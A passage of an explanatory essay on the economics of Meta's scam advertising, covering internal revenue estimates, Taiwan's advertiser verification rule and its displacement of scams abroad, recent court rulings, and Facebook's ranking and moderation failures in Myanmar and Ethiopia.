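A lower threshold would still have missed many scams, because Meta's rules did not forbid them. In autumn 2024 the Singapore police gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore. Meta's staff found that 23 per cent broke its policies and the other 77 per cent "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The police had flagged fake concert tickets, designer clothes at 80 per cent off, and job offers from people posing as large technology companies. Since the police had identified the harm, Meta could have rewritten its rules to cover it.

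### The figures in the firm's test

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16bn, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower because many of the advertisements were legitimate, but he declined to give the corrected figure.

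A narrower estimate, from November 2024, put revenue from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, at $3.5bn every six months. Staff thought this was almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. Elsewhere, staff treated fines as certain and expected them to be as high as $1bn.

The constraint that regulators most often ask for is advertiser verification, an identity check that an advertiser must pass before its advertisements run. Meta's staff estimated what it would cost to verify everyone. The figures cover different periods and are not equally reliable:

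| Quantity | Amount | Period | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from scams and banned goods | $16bn | One year (2024) | Projection; too high, according to Meta |
| Revenue from scams of higher legal risk | $3.5bn | Six months | Internal estimate |
| Expected fines | Up to $1bn | None given | Guess |
| Revenue that enforcement could cost | 0.15%, about $135m | Six months (early 2025) | Limit according to staff, projection according to Meta |
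| Introducing universal verification | About $2bn | Apparently one-off | Internal estimate |
| Revenue lost through verification | Up to 4.8%, or $7.9bn at 2024 revenue | Each year | Upper limit |

In the firm's test, L is then at most $9.9bn in the first year and $7.9bn in each later year. The expected penalty, pF, is at most $1bn, and verification would not have prevented all of it. For the constraint to be worthwhile in the first year at these figures, the reputational gain, R, would have to be about $9bn. Even if the true loss of revenue were only a quarter of the upper limit, it would be about $2bn a year, twice the largest fine that staff expected.

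Removing the riskiest advertisements would probably benefit society, even if Meta lost money by it. Scammers would not go on paying Meta $7bn a year for these advertisements unless they expected to take more than that from their victims, so the harm H is probably above $7bn a year. Removing the advertisements would cost Meta less than $7bn a year, because the next bidder would pay something for the space. Blocking honest advertisers by mistake would add to the cost, but the sums would have to be large to reverse the result.

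Meta's staff calculated that it could cost the company as much as $9.3bn if rules in Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. Such a change in the law would have brought the two tests closer together.

In the first half of 2025, the 0.15 per cent limit applied to the team that vetted suspicious advertisers. Its manager told staff that "we have specific revenue guardrails", and the limit covered honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as scams. This reverses the constrained problem in the first section, because the team had to reduce harm subject to a limit on lost profit. That limit, $135m, was about 4 per cent of what Meta earned from the riskiest scams in six months.

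Stone said that the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another of Meta's plans partly supports this. Executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. The first cut alone means removing advertisements worth nearly 3 per cent of revenue. Meta could do that within a limit of 0.15 per cent only if other advertisers bought most of the space, or if other teams removed many of the advertisements.

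Concern for its reputation led Meta to prioritize some scams over others. In 2022, when it classed scam advertising as a "low severity" problem, it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands, because these scams upset advertisers and public figures. A person who loses money to a fake investment fund does not have that influence with the company.

Meta also influenced p, the detection probability. In 2024 it feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers. Its staff learned that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. The staff repeatedly ran the searches regulators were most likely to make and deleted the scams they found, to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the requirement. Stone replied that Meta removes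 these advertisements from its platforms, so fewer scams in the library means fewer scams overall. Each deletion did take down a real scam, but once staff have cleaned the results of the likely searches, a regulator can no longer learn much from them about Meta's other advertisements.

As evidence of progress, Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. That probably reflects some real improvement, but people who get no answer may also stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters sending messages.

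### The crackdown in China

China bans its citizens from using Meta's platforms but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. Those companies spent $18.4bn with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of that came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study the problem, concluded that the Chinese authorities do not interfere when the victims are overseas.

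Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and the banned share fell from 19 to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Late that year the team was asked to pause, which an internal document attributes to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent.

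Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue come to about $1.8bn a year at 2024 sales. In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had carried $28m of banned advertising in a month. Most of it came from accounts with special protection, which let advertisements flagged by automated systems keep running until a person had reviewed them. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind the accounts, and a colleague answered that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

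He also said that the special team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Some of the rebound may have come from scammers adapting, which they would have done anyway. Still, the team halved the banned share within six months, so Meta evidently had the means to reduce it. In February 2025 managers dropped the goal of bringing Chinese advertisements into line with the rest of the world and aimed only to hold China's share of global harm steady. Stone attributed that decision to a focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

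### Why Google chose differently

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90 per cent of them. At Meta, verified advertisers accounted for 70 per cent of revenue by late 2025. Because large advertisers bring in much of Meta's revenue, the share of its advertisers that were verified was probably lower.

Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising and answer to many of the same regulators, but only Google verified nearly all its advertisers. This may be partly because Google started early. A company that checks identities before scams become a large business never comes to depend on the income. By 2024, Meta roughly estimated that a tenth of its revenue was in doubt, and its managers worried that a sudden drop would upset their financial projections. Meta also charges businesses up to $349.99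 a month for a badge that includes an identity check, and managers feared that verifying all advertisers would reduce sales of the badge.

Google's choice may also have made Meta's more profitable. In the two-firm table in the first section, an unconstrained firm gains when its rival adds a constraint. Scammers whom Google turns away can advertise elsewhere, and in April 2025 an internal Meta review of online forums for fraudsters concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. But Google has no reason to act alone in the same table, so it must have expected a smaller loss or a larger benefit than Meta did. One benefit may have been influence over the rules. Meta's staff wrote that Google's policy was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations", and that shift puts pressure on competitors that have not yet paid for the checks.

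Economics did not make the difference inevitable. In November 2024 Meta's strategists proposed verifying all advertisers voluntarily, so that the company could set the timetable and the definitions. Staff planned an announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it and then dropped it. According to Reuters, an internal document records the leadership's change of mind but not the reason for it.

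### What the courts have punished

On 21 October 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $25bn, 25 times the largest fine its staff had expected over scam advertising. The case concerned Meta's public statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, rather than scams. It grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users.

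The jury examined 29 public statements and found 26 of them wilfully deceptive. *Meta loses New Mexico Facebook trial as jury finds 43.9 million violations* (Rijo, 2026) reconstructs how the jury reached its total of 43,899,720 violations. For each of 11 statements, mostly to newspapers and broadcasters, the jury entered 2,100,000 violations, roughly the population of the state. For each of the other 15, made through Facebook's own channels, it entered 1,386,648, close to the state's estimate of its Facebook users. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or about $219.5bn in all. Judge Francis Mathew cut the penalty to about $570 per violation, as Hendricks (2026) reported in *No corporation is too powerful*, and interest adds 15 per cent a year until Meta pays.

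Meta may never pay that much. Its chief legal officer said the company was confident of winning on appeal, and the state's attorney general expects an appeal to take three or four years. Legal experts quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) said the weakest point is the count, because the state did not have to prove that any particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45bn. That summer, 46 other states and two territories settled their own cases with the company for a total of $459m. These outcomes give a firm very little evidence for estimating F.

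Penalties for deceptive statements avoid the problem of detection, because the statements are public and the state doesn't have to trace a loss from a learning system to a victim. But these penalties are also less closely tied to the system itself. The jury found Facebook's practices unconscionable in every area it considered, yet the 43.9 million violations behind the penalty were all counted by multiplying statements by the size of their audiences. A company that wants to avoid a similar judgment can change its system to fit its promises, or it can promise less, which is usually cheaper. Promising less has a cost too, since users and advertisers want reassurance, but it may be small compared with the cost of verifying every advertiser.

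The judgment gives firms another reason not to study their own systems. Mathew found that Facebook continued to make promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. It would have been harder to prove wilful deception by a firm that had never asked its employees. Mathew postponed a decision on the state's request for an independent monitor, which would reach further into how the company operates.

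Rhode Island sued Meta specifically over scam advertising on 22 October 2026, relying partly on the documents that Reuters had described. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state accuses Meta of telling users it was keeping them safe while it profited from fraud, charged suspected scammers more instead of blocking them, and sometimes helped them through its AI tools. The state wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, a monitor and Meta's profits from the advertisements. Giving up the profits would most affect the firm's comparison of revenue with fines, because Meta's staff had reasoned that scam revenue exceeded any likely settlement. Meta disputes the Reuters reporting and says it fights scams aggressively.

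The plaintiffs in Germany were the operator of a financial website and its founder, whose name and image scammers had used in fake investment advertisements. They had reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the material. On 16 September 2026 the court held Meta liable for the advertisements even though third parties had placed them, and ordered it to disclose its revenue from them, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). The ruling is open to appeal, and Meta said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. Unlike most people who lose money to such advertisements, these plaintiffs knew which company had shown the advertisements and had a record of their complaints.

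### Meta's new target and the European case

Meta has changed its policy since the documents came out. Meta (2026) announced in March 2026 that verified advertisers would bring in 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent, and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. The announcement came four months after the first Reuters story, but lawsuits and regulators were also pressing the company. PPC Land (2026) noted that Meta had not disclosed how it would verify the additional advertisers. The day after the announcement, Sweden's online advertising association expelled Meta for doing too little about deceptive advertisements.

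A target based on revenue costs Meta less than verifying every advertiser, because it can start with those who spend most. But a tenth of its advertising revenue could still come from unverified advertisers. That would be $24bn in 2026, based on WARC Media's forecast of $240bn, reported in Campaign India's *Meta's AI-led advertising growth accelerates in 2026*. In November Sezen Yeşil, who directs Meta's public policy in Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said 50 per cent of advertisers were already verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026), though that may not be a worldwide figure.

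On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in four annual assessments, but the risk stayed largely unchanged, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission suggests remedies including advertiser verification and better ways for users to report scams. Stone answered, "We flat out reject this." *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) reports his argument that the Commission overlooks work users don't see. He said Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone had reported them.

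This law, unlike New Mexico's, covers the system itself, regardless of what the company says about it. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $14bn based on the 2026 forecast. Verification might cost 4.8 per cent of revenue a year, so the maximum fine would be more than one year's cost but less than two years'. The Commission's powers also apply only in Europe, and when Taiwan made verification compulsory, Meta's system showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead.

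## Taiwan's advertiser verification rule and the harm it moved abroad

Taiwan has 23 million people and is a small market for Meta. In 2023, after a surge of advertisements for fake investments, Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Some of the advertisements had used the names of well-known people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The police could also require a platform to take down a suspect investment advertisement within 24 hours. According to the Taipei Times (2023), a platform that missed the deadline faced a fine of NT$120,000 (about $3,700), or NT$600,000 for each breach after the fifth.

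Meta told Taiwan's regulators that it needed more time, and they agreed. Months later, the regulators were still dissatisfied, according to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal documents that Carrier Management republished. In 2024 Taiwan passed a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which since 1 January 2025 has required Meta, Google, TikTok and the messaging service LINE to verify every advertiser and disclose who is behind each advertisement.

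Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, and that leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

### Why the threat worked

Before the rule, Meta's staff estimated that 18 per cent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342m a year, broke its rules against false advertising or banned products. That implies total advertising revenue there of about $1.9bn a year. At $180,000 each, 1,900 fines would equal the revenue from the rule-breaking advertisements, and about 10,600 would equal the total. The police counted more than 119,000 fake investment advertisements on Facebook in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2025). Fines for one in sixty of those would have cost Meta more than turning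 away every rule-breaking advertiser in the country.

The threat would have been weaker if officials had needed to prove each fraud, because they would have had to find victims and trace a seller who is often abroad. Instead, they need to show only that an advertisement lacks a verified sponsor, which they can do by looking at it and asking Meta for its records. The draft rules summarised by Global Compliance News (2024) require platforms to recheck sponsors' details at least four times a year and keep the records for three years so that regulators can inspect them. Once an official has seen an advertisement, the detection probability in the firm's test is close to 100 per cent, even if nobody has lost money.

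Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes a vaguer duty than Taiwan's rule, requiring certain platforms to use "proportionate systems and processes" against fraudulent advertising. A company can argue for years about what is proportionate, but it has much less room to dispute whether it checked an advertiser's identity.

Taiwan's law also allows penalties other than fines. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, the authorities can restrict or block access to a platform that commits serious breaches. A platform that ignores an official notice may also have to share liability with the scammer for the victims' losses.

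### The fines so far

Taiwan first fined Meta in May 2025, over two advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In June the Ministry of Digital Affairs fined Meta over 23 more and found a "major systematic oversight" in how the company managed advertising, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. The third fine followed complaints from the Taipei city government. The broadcaster TVBS reported that the complaints covered 77 advertisements that Meta had removed too late and 1,686 that lacked proper disclosure.

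| Fine in 2025 | Amount | Cases | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | NT$1m ($33,000) | 2 | $16,600 |
| June | NT$15m ($502,000) | 23 | $21,800 |
| August | NT$2.5m ($82,000) | 1,763 | $46 |

The total for the year was about $590,000, or little more than three advertisements at the threatened rate.

Meta blamed the late removals on the city's use of paper notices, which meant that someone had to type in each web address by hand and could easily confuse 1 with l or 0 with O, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. The ministry fined Meta anyway, but it also set up electronic reporting for local governments.

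At $46 a case, fines for all 119,000 advertisements that police counted in 2024 would total about $5.5m. A firm that expected such fines would have had little reason to hurry. Meta's staff made their calculation before the ministry had fined anyone, using the figure regulators had given them. The law still allows fines of up to NT$100m (about $3m) for severe breaches, so Meta cannot count on leniency, but the threat is probably weaker than it was.

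In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta another NT$5m for failing to disclose AI-generated images of people in advertisements, and NT$5m for its handling of scam advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99 per cent of reported links within 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. The next day, opposition legislators complained that the fines averaged only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case. They asked the ministry to publish a clear scale of penalties and use the NT$100m maximum, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*.

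### How far scam advertising fell

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar requirement. Taiwan's ministry reported falls of 96 per cent for investment scams and 94 per cent for identity impersonation over about a year.

Both figures could be right, because Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry measured two types of scam after several changes at once. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms, opened a portal for the public to report scams, and formed partnerships with companies to detect them. The 29 per cent is therefore the better guide to the effect of verification alone, though it is the top of a range. Identity checks also let some bad advertisers through. Meta's staff found that advertisers in Taiwan who had submitted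 their details still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones.

Some scammers may have changed what they advertise. "One-page shopping scams" rose by 733 per cent in Taiwan in the first half of 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). The rise may be that large because the starting figure was small, but the ministry's two categories would not capture a move from fake investments to fake shops.

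Fraudsters also still target Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, 3.1 million of them in 2026. Removals averaged about 355,000 a month before 2026 and 480,000 a month since. Better detection might explain the increase, but removals should have fallen if verification had deterred most scammers from trying.

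### How the advertisements moved

An advertiser on Meta can choose several countries for one campaign. When verification stopped an advertiser from reaching people in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often in the other chosen countries. In March 2025 staff wrote that "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well." Nobody had to decide to send the scams abroad, because the system spent the campaign's budget in the countries that remained.

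Suppose a scammer spends $1,200 a day on advertising across four countries, and every $100 results in one victim. At first the system spends $300 in each country, so each has three victims a day. Then one country requires an identity check that the scammer cannot pass, and the system spends $400 in each of the other three. The table shows the effect of more countries requiring the check.

| Countries requiring verification | Victims a day in each remaining country | Total victims a day | Scammer's daily payment to Meta |
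|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | $1,200 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | $1,200 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | $1,200 |
| 4 | None remaining | 0 | $0 |

The first country to act protects all three of its daily victims, but each of its neighbours gains one more victim a day. Meta loses nothing from this scammer until the last country acts.

Real scams do not move between countries quite so easily. A fake endorsement by a Taiwanese celebrity is of little use in Brazil, and extra money spent in one country tends to reach less promising targets. If each extra $100 yielded only half a victim on average, the first country's rule would reduce the total from 12 victims to 10.5, and Meta would still collect $1,200. In practice, Meta recovered much, but not all, of the revenue it lost in Taiwan.

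This makes L, the profit lost by adding the constraint, small when one country has the rule and much larger when every country does. It also means Taiwan's figures overstate the global benefit, because they count an advertisement that moved to India as prevented.

Displacement also gives other governments a reason to act, since each new rule sends more scams to the countries without one. Meta's staff warned in briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg that regulators in those countries were likely to crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes.

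When Horwitz placed test advertisements for a get-rich-quick scheme, Meta's system would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, but it ran the advertisements in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He picked India and Brazil because Meta's tools suggested that engagement would be cheaper there. More than three dozen people responded, including a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Horwitz selected the countries himself, so his test did not measure automatic rerouting, but it did confirm that the protection in Taiwan and Singapore did not extend to those other markets.

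### Verifying only where the law requires it

Meta could introduce verification for all advertisers in any country in less than six weeks, according to its own documents. In 2018 it began requiring identity documents and a confirmed American address from political advertisers in the United States, after Russians posed as American activists during the 2016 election. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, expected the company to extend the checks to other advertisers.

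Instead, Meta adopted what staff called a "reactive only" stance: it would accept universal verification only if lawmakers required it. That makes commercial sense if a rule in one country costs little and a worldwide policy costs billions. In October 2024, executives similarly proposed concentrating other enforcement on countries where they feared regulation soon, according to the Reuters stories that The Pulitzer Prizes republished.

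Meta staff also wrote a "general global playbook" for dealing with governments that were considering a verification rule. Under the playbook, Meta would offer a voluntary scheme about a year before the expected rule and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it would require "new and risky" advertisers to be verified. If the government still made verification compulsory for everyone, Meta would keep asking for an extension.

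In Hong Kong, Meta helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, which Google also signed. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues in July 2025 that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have required financial advertisers to be verified, and that the final text contained no new commitments. The Hong Kong regulators said those involved in the charter had no power to impose verification. Google said it signed because it thought the charter would help its customers.

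In Japan, Meta's staff relied on removing scam advertisements that appeared in the Ad Library searches regulators were likely to run. By the end, they were finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator, Takayuki Kobayashi, told a local news outlet that fraudulent advertisements were already decreasing. Staff described their aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and later compiled lists of words that regulators in other countries might search for. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called this "regulatory theater".

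Japanese regulators' searches were predictable, so Meta could easily prepare for them. Taiwan's police and city governments can report any advertisement they come across, and each one without proper disclosure is a breach. Meta would have to fix nearly all of its advertisements there to look good, rather than the few hundred a regulator was likely to find.

Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and said it was not company policy to act only when forced. He also said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other, more effective tools. Meta's own tests support that last point, since verification left at least 71 per cent of scam advertisements in place. But the playbook's repeated requests for more time are hard to explain except as attempts to delay.

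### Pressure for similar rules in Europe

Singapore said in late 2025 that it would widen its existing verification measures. The European Commission has suggested that Meta verify advertisers but has not ordered it to, so the EU has no results to compare with Taiwan's.

A test by consumer groups gives some idea of how well voluntary enforcement works. Between December 2025 and March 2026, groups in 13 countries reported nearly 900 apparently illegal advertisements to Meta, TikTok and Google. The companies removed 27 per cent of the advertisements and rejected or ignored 52 per cent of the reports, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟初步认定Meta诈骗广告防控违规* (2026). These figures combine the three companies, so Meta's own record may be better or worse.

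In August 2026 Poland asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250m over scam advertisements (Dunya News, *Poland asks EU to fine Meta €250 million*, 2026). That would be far larger than anything Taiwan has charged, but unlike a fine for each advertisement, it would not grow with every scam Meta ran. A verification rule covering all 27 member states would probably do more, because scammers would have fewer other countries to advertise in and Meta would find it harder to recover the lost revenue elsewhere.

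## Costs in poorer countries: Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia, and jobs lost to automation

Taiwan could threaten Meta with fines larger than its profits there, and officials could find a breach just by looking at an advertisement. Governments of poorer countries seldom have that kind of leverage over the company. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, where many people get their news from Facebook, users called for violence against other ethnic groups, and Meta had few people or programs that could read their posts.

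### How a feed ranks posts

A learning system orders the posts in a Facebook feed. For each post it could show, the system predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. It therefore favours engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and time spent.

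In 2018 Facebook changed the weights to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like counted for 1 point, a reshare or an emoji reaction for 5, and a substantial comment for 30. In simplified form, a post's score was then

score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reshare or reaction) + 30 × P(comment)

where P is the predicted probability. Suppose a wedding photograph has a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reshare and a 1 per cent chance of a comment. It scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30, or 0.55. A post that accuses a named teacher of helping rebels has chances of 5, 6 and 4 per cent, and scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.20, or 1.55. The accusation goes to the top, although a quarter as many people would like it. Someone who comments to defend the teacher raises the score as much as someone who threatens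 him.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave internal documents to regulators and Congress in 2021, said the change made the network more divisive, as Fortune (2021) reported. Mark Zuckerberg replied that advertisers do not want their ads next to angry posts, so Facebook has no commercial reason to promote such posts. This is a fair point about the United States, but advertisers put less pressure on Facebook in countries where large companies buy little ad space.

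### Why the same safeguard costs more in a poor country

Facebook has to recognise hateful posts before it can push them down the feed. A classifier learns to do this from thousands of posts that fluent speakers have labelled as hateful or harmless, and reviewers then check the doubtful cases. Building a classifier takes about as much work for a language with one million users as for one with a hundred million.

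In the example below, the poor country has about as many users as Ethiopia had in 2021, and four main languages. The other figures are invented.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 7 million |
| Languages | 1 | 4 |
| Revenue per user, per year | $200 | $2 |
| Total revenue | $40bn | $14m |
| Classifiers, at $3m per language | $3m | $12m |
| Reviewers, at $0.20 per user | $40m | $1.4m |
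| Total cost of safeguards | $43m | $13.4m |
| Share of revenue | 0.1% | 96% |

Meta could easily afford the $13.4m, since its net profit of $11.6bn for the third quarter of 2023 works out to that much about every two and a half hours. But the firm's test is whether the spending would pay for itself through lower expected penalties or a better reputation, and the gain in reputation is small when few advertisers or journalists in the company's main markets can read the posts.

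A law requiring the safeguards would be limited in a different way, because a company does better to leave a country once complying costs more than it earns there, as Meta's staff calculated in Taiwan. Leaving would also harm the public. In 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, cited experts who said that Ethiopian media barely covered the areas in conflict and that people relied on Facebook instead.

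In 2020 Facebook put 87 per cent of its budget for developing misinformation-detection algorithms into the United States and 13 per cent into the rest of the world, according to an internal document reported by the NZ Herald. About a tenth of its daily users were in North America, so the budget per user was roughly 60 times higher there. A company spokesman said the figures were incomplete because they did not include third-party fact-checkers, most of whom work outside the United States.

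Revenue explains only part of the gap, since the United States brought in less than half of Facebook's income. It was also an election year, and American politicians and reporters were watching the company closely.

Some constraints need no classifier because they don't depend on what a post says. For example, Facebook can limit how often people reshare any post, or stop giving extra weight to predicted comments. These limits avoid the expense of a classifier but reduce engagement. If they lowered revenue by 5 per cent, Facebook would lose $2bn a year in the rich country and $700,000 in the poor one. The expense of labelling Amharic posts therefore doesn't justify failing to use these limits in Ethiopia. Managers may have resisted them because their targets counted interactions, and an interaction in Ethiopia counts as much as one in Ohio even if it earns far less. Meta also told investors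 that it expected most of its future user growth in regions with low revenue per user, which gives it a reason to protect activity there.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A year later a UN fact-finding mission called for the country's top generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It also found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively.

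The mission didn't determine how much of the violence the posts caused. It asked for an independent study of this and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. Nobody had measured the side cost C from the first section, so nobody could have put it into the ranking system's objective.

Facebook commissioned a review from Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, which reported in November 2018. When Facebook published the review, it agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

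Soldiers and armed civilians did the killing, and military officers ran some of the pages that spread propaganda. How much the ranking system contributed is much less certain. The ranking change that Haugen criticised came in 2018, after the worst of the violence, so it cannot have been a cause, although the earlier feed also favoured posts likely to get a response. A chronological feed would still have shown the army's posts to everyone who followed its pages.

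Facebook banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army in August 2018 and had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of that year. In 2019 it said it had begun to reduce the reach of people in Myanmar who repeatedly broke its rules. In 2020 it still had no algorithm to screen for misinformation in Burmese, according to a document described by TIME.

### Ethiopia

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which ran the northern region of Tigray. Facebook had been warned nearly a year earlier, when the UN's expert on freedom of expression urged social media companies to set up channels for local groups to report dangerous posts quickly. It had another warning in mid-2020, when riots after the murder of the singer Hachalu Hundessa left at least 150 people dead and calls for violence spread quickly on the platform. The company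 then translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo for the first time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook’s Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*.

Facebook prioritized the two languages in the first half of 2021, according to MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread, don’t match demographic realities*. Together they have almost 95 million speakers. But Haugen said that building even minimal moderation in a new language can take up to a year, and in late 2021 Facebook still lacked classifiers for hate speech and misinformation in Ethiopia. Its two fact-checking partners had five people there for seven million users. Facebook's own researchers had repeatedly warned that it was badly equipped to deal with such material in languages other than English, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*.

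In October 2021, an activist with more than 120,000 followers posted a message urging people to turn on neighbours from the Tigrayan ethnic group. Users shared it over 900 times before Facebook took it down.

That same month, posts on Facebook accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, of supporting the rebels. The posts included his home address, his son Abrham says in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026). On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home and shot him dead. Abrham says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts.

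Facebook told CNN that it had been "actively focused on Ethiopia" and had spent two years adding local staff and review capacity, KION reported. It said it now covered Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Some of the Ethiopian organisations that reported posts to Meta were dissatisfied, and one said Facebook staff had told it they were not "arbiters of truth" (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). More recently, an Ethiopian journalist told Poynter (2025) that the tool Facebook uses to find material for fact-checkers still mostly turns up rumours and vague claims in Amharic and Oromo.

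In a crisis, Meta also uses temporary limits, such as lowering the ranking of posts that a classifier flags as likely incitement before a reviewer has seen them. It adopted such safeguards around the 2020 American election, and Haugen accused it of switching them off too soon, before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The company replied that it had adjusted them as the signs of danger changed, and that blaming the attack on that decision was wrong. Limits that depend on a classifier would have done little for Ethiopia in 2020, because there was no classifier to apply them.

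Gathimba argues that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts in order to protect its engagement figures. Soft actions, such as showing a post to fewer people, are defensible when a classifier is often wrong, but the case for them is weak when a post gives a man's address and calls him a traitor.

### What a court would have to decide

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. His co-plaintiffs were Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International whom posts had also accused of links to the rebels, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation. They want a $2.4bn fund for victims of hate and violence incited on Facebook, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

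Meta argued that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that is not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in American courts. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Meta tells its investors that it may have less protection abroad. Because of Section 230, Rohingya refugees who sued in California in 2021 for at least $150bn asked the court to apply Myanmar's law. A federal court dismissed their case without a trial on what Facebook's ranking had done.

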